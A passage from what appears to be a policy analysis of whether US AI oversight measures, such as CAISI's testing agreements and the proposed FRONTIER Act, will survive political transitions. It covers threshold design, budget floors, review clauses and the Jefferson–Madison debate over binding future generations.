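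| Human judgement over autonomous weapons | In the Senate committee's defence bill | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| California and New York laws | Enacted | State law only | State officials, not a federal agency | Yes | Unclear |
| CAISI's testing agreements | In force | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review under Order 14409 | In force | No | No: several agencies share it | Yes | No |
| September accord | Signed | No | No: company boards | Yes | No |

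Judging by the older cases, the CAISI bill would make little difference to whether CAISI survives, because policies with an owning agency and a shared threat almost always survived without a statute. Order 14409 and the accord have neither an owning agency nor a statute, and a third of such policies failed. Of today's arrangements, the review under Order 14409 is the most likely to need help.

The older cases are weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act, because only the satellite controls combined a statute with heavy costs to companies. The scores also don't measure quality. CAISI could survive with twice the budget and test only Chinese models. The 2024 Republican platform was a better guide to the fate of Biden's AI order than any of the four predictors, so the party platforms of summer 2028 may be more useful than this table.

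### Design choices

Congress could put the function in the statute and leave the technical thresholds to agency rules, because when it wrote the satellite controls into law, correcting them took about fifteen years. The FRONTIER Act does part of this. The new office could change the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the sponsors' summary mentions only raising them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing, and an office that could only raise the computing threshold would cover fewer of them. An administration that disliked the law could also raise the thresholds until they covered almost nobody. Congress could address both problems by letting the office lower the thresholds as well as raise them, and by requiring it to always cover a minimum number of leading developers.

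A dedicated budget line would also help, since Congress twice saved the space traffic system by restoring a specific sum. CAISI's 2026 funding was "up to" $10 million, so NIST could legally spend less. A minimum would be harder to ignore. It would cost little, as even Obernolte's $100 million is about a fortieth of the price of one SLS launch.

Tests are more likely to survive with an agency that needs the results for another purpose, as the NSA needed the descriptions of products bound for export that it got from encryption reviews. The General Services Administration already relies on CAISI to help test models that federal agencies buy. If purchasing officers and power grid operators came to depend on the centre's results, people outside AI policy would complain about cuts. But an office that mainly serves buyers may stop looking for dangers that buyers don't care about.

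Policies last longer once companies have built their operations around them, as airlines did with deregulation. Developers already publish safety frameworks for California, and six companies promised outside audits in the September accord, so a federal duty to do both would add little expense. The verifiers would become an industry with its own reason to defend the law. They would also depend on developers for income, and the FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether they remain independent.

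Companies need time to adjust before the transition, and the schedule is tight. The FRONTIER Act gives the new office 180 days to write each of its three main rules. If the 2028 cut-off for the Congressional Review Act falls in mid-August, as it did in 2024, Congress would have to pass the bill by about 18 February 2028 for rules finished on time to be protected from repeal under that Act. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a new Congress could strike down a late rule in 2029.

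Congress could set review dates instead of expiry dates. The information-sharing law had an expiry date, which let one committee chairman keep it on short extensions for more than a year. A review clause would require the office to report every two or three years on whether its thresholds still made sense, and the law would stay in force if Congress did nothing. The CAISI bill's authorisation does expire, but not until fiscal 2032, after the next presidential transition.

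### The case against durability

The objection that AI rules should not last is stronger against numbers in a statute than against a statute that creates an office to choose them. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that computing thresholds were short-sighted because the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The FRONTIER Act still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden chose in 2023. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, accept the limits of the measure but think it works as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Their view is reasonable as long as someone can change the threshold.

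Congress might also lock in rules that are too weak. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Under the July bill, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test sets no limit on the risk itself, and states could not add a stricter one. Trahan replies that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident" and that waiting for a better bill leaves nothing in place. She has a point, but a weak federal floor would address it just as well without preempting state laws, which is the main source of the lock-in danger.

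Thomas Jefferson made the democratic objection to lasting laws in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that one generation could not bind the next and that every law should expire after 19 years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because interest groups and divided legislatures could prevent a majority from using it. The Senate filibuster can do this, and voters in 2024 elected a president whose platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Madison replied that people consent to existing laws by not repealing them, and that laws which kept expiring would leave everyone uncertain about their rights. Companies now face that uncertainty when deciding whether to invest in safety staff.

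Jefferson's argument is a good reason to let each president change a testing office's thresholds, priorities and leadership, as most of the policies that lasted allowed. It is a less convincing reason to let a president end the testing with one signature. Voters who regret losing an oversight law can elect a Congress that restores it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights became public in the meantime. Supporters of lighter regulation can answer that delay also does permanent harm, for example when an attacker finds a security flaw that the delayed model would have found first. Nobody has measured how these harms compare, which is an argument for requiring regular reviews.
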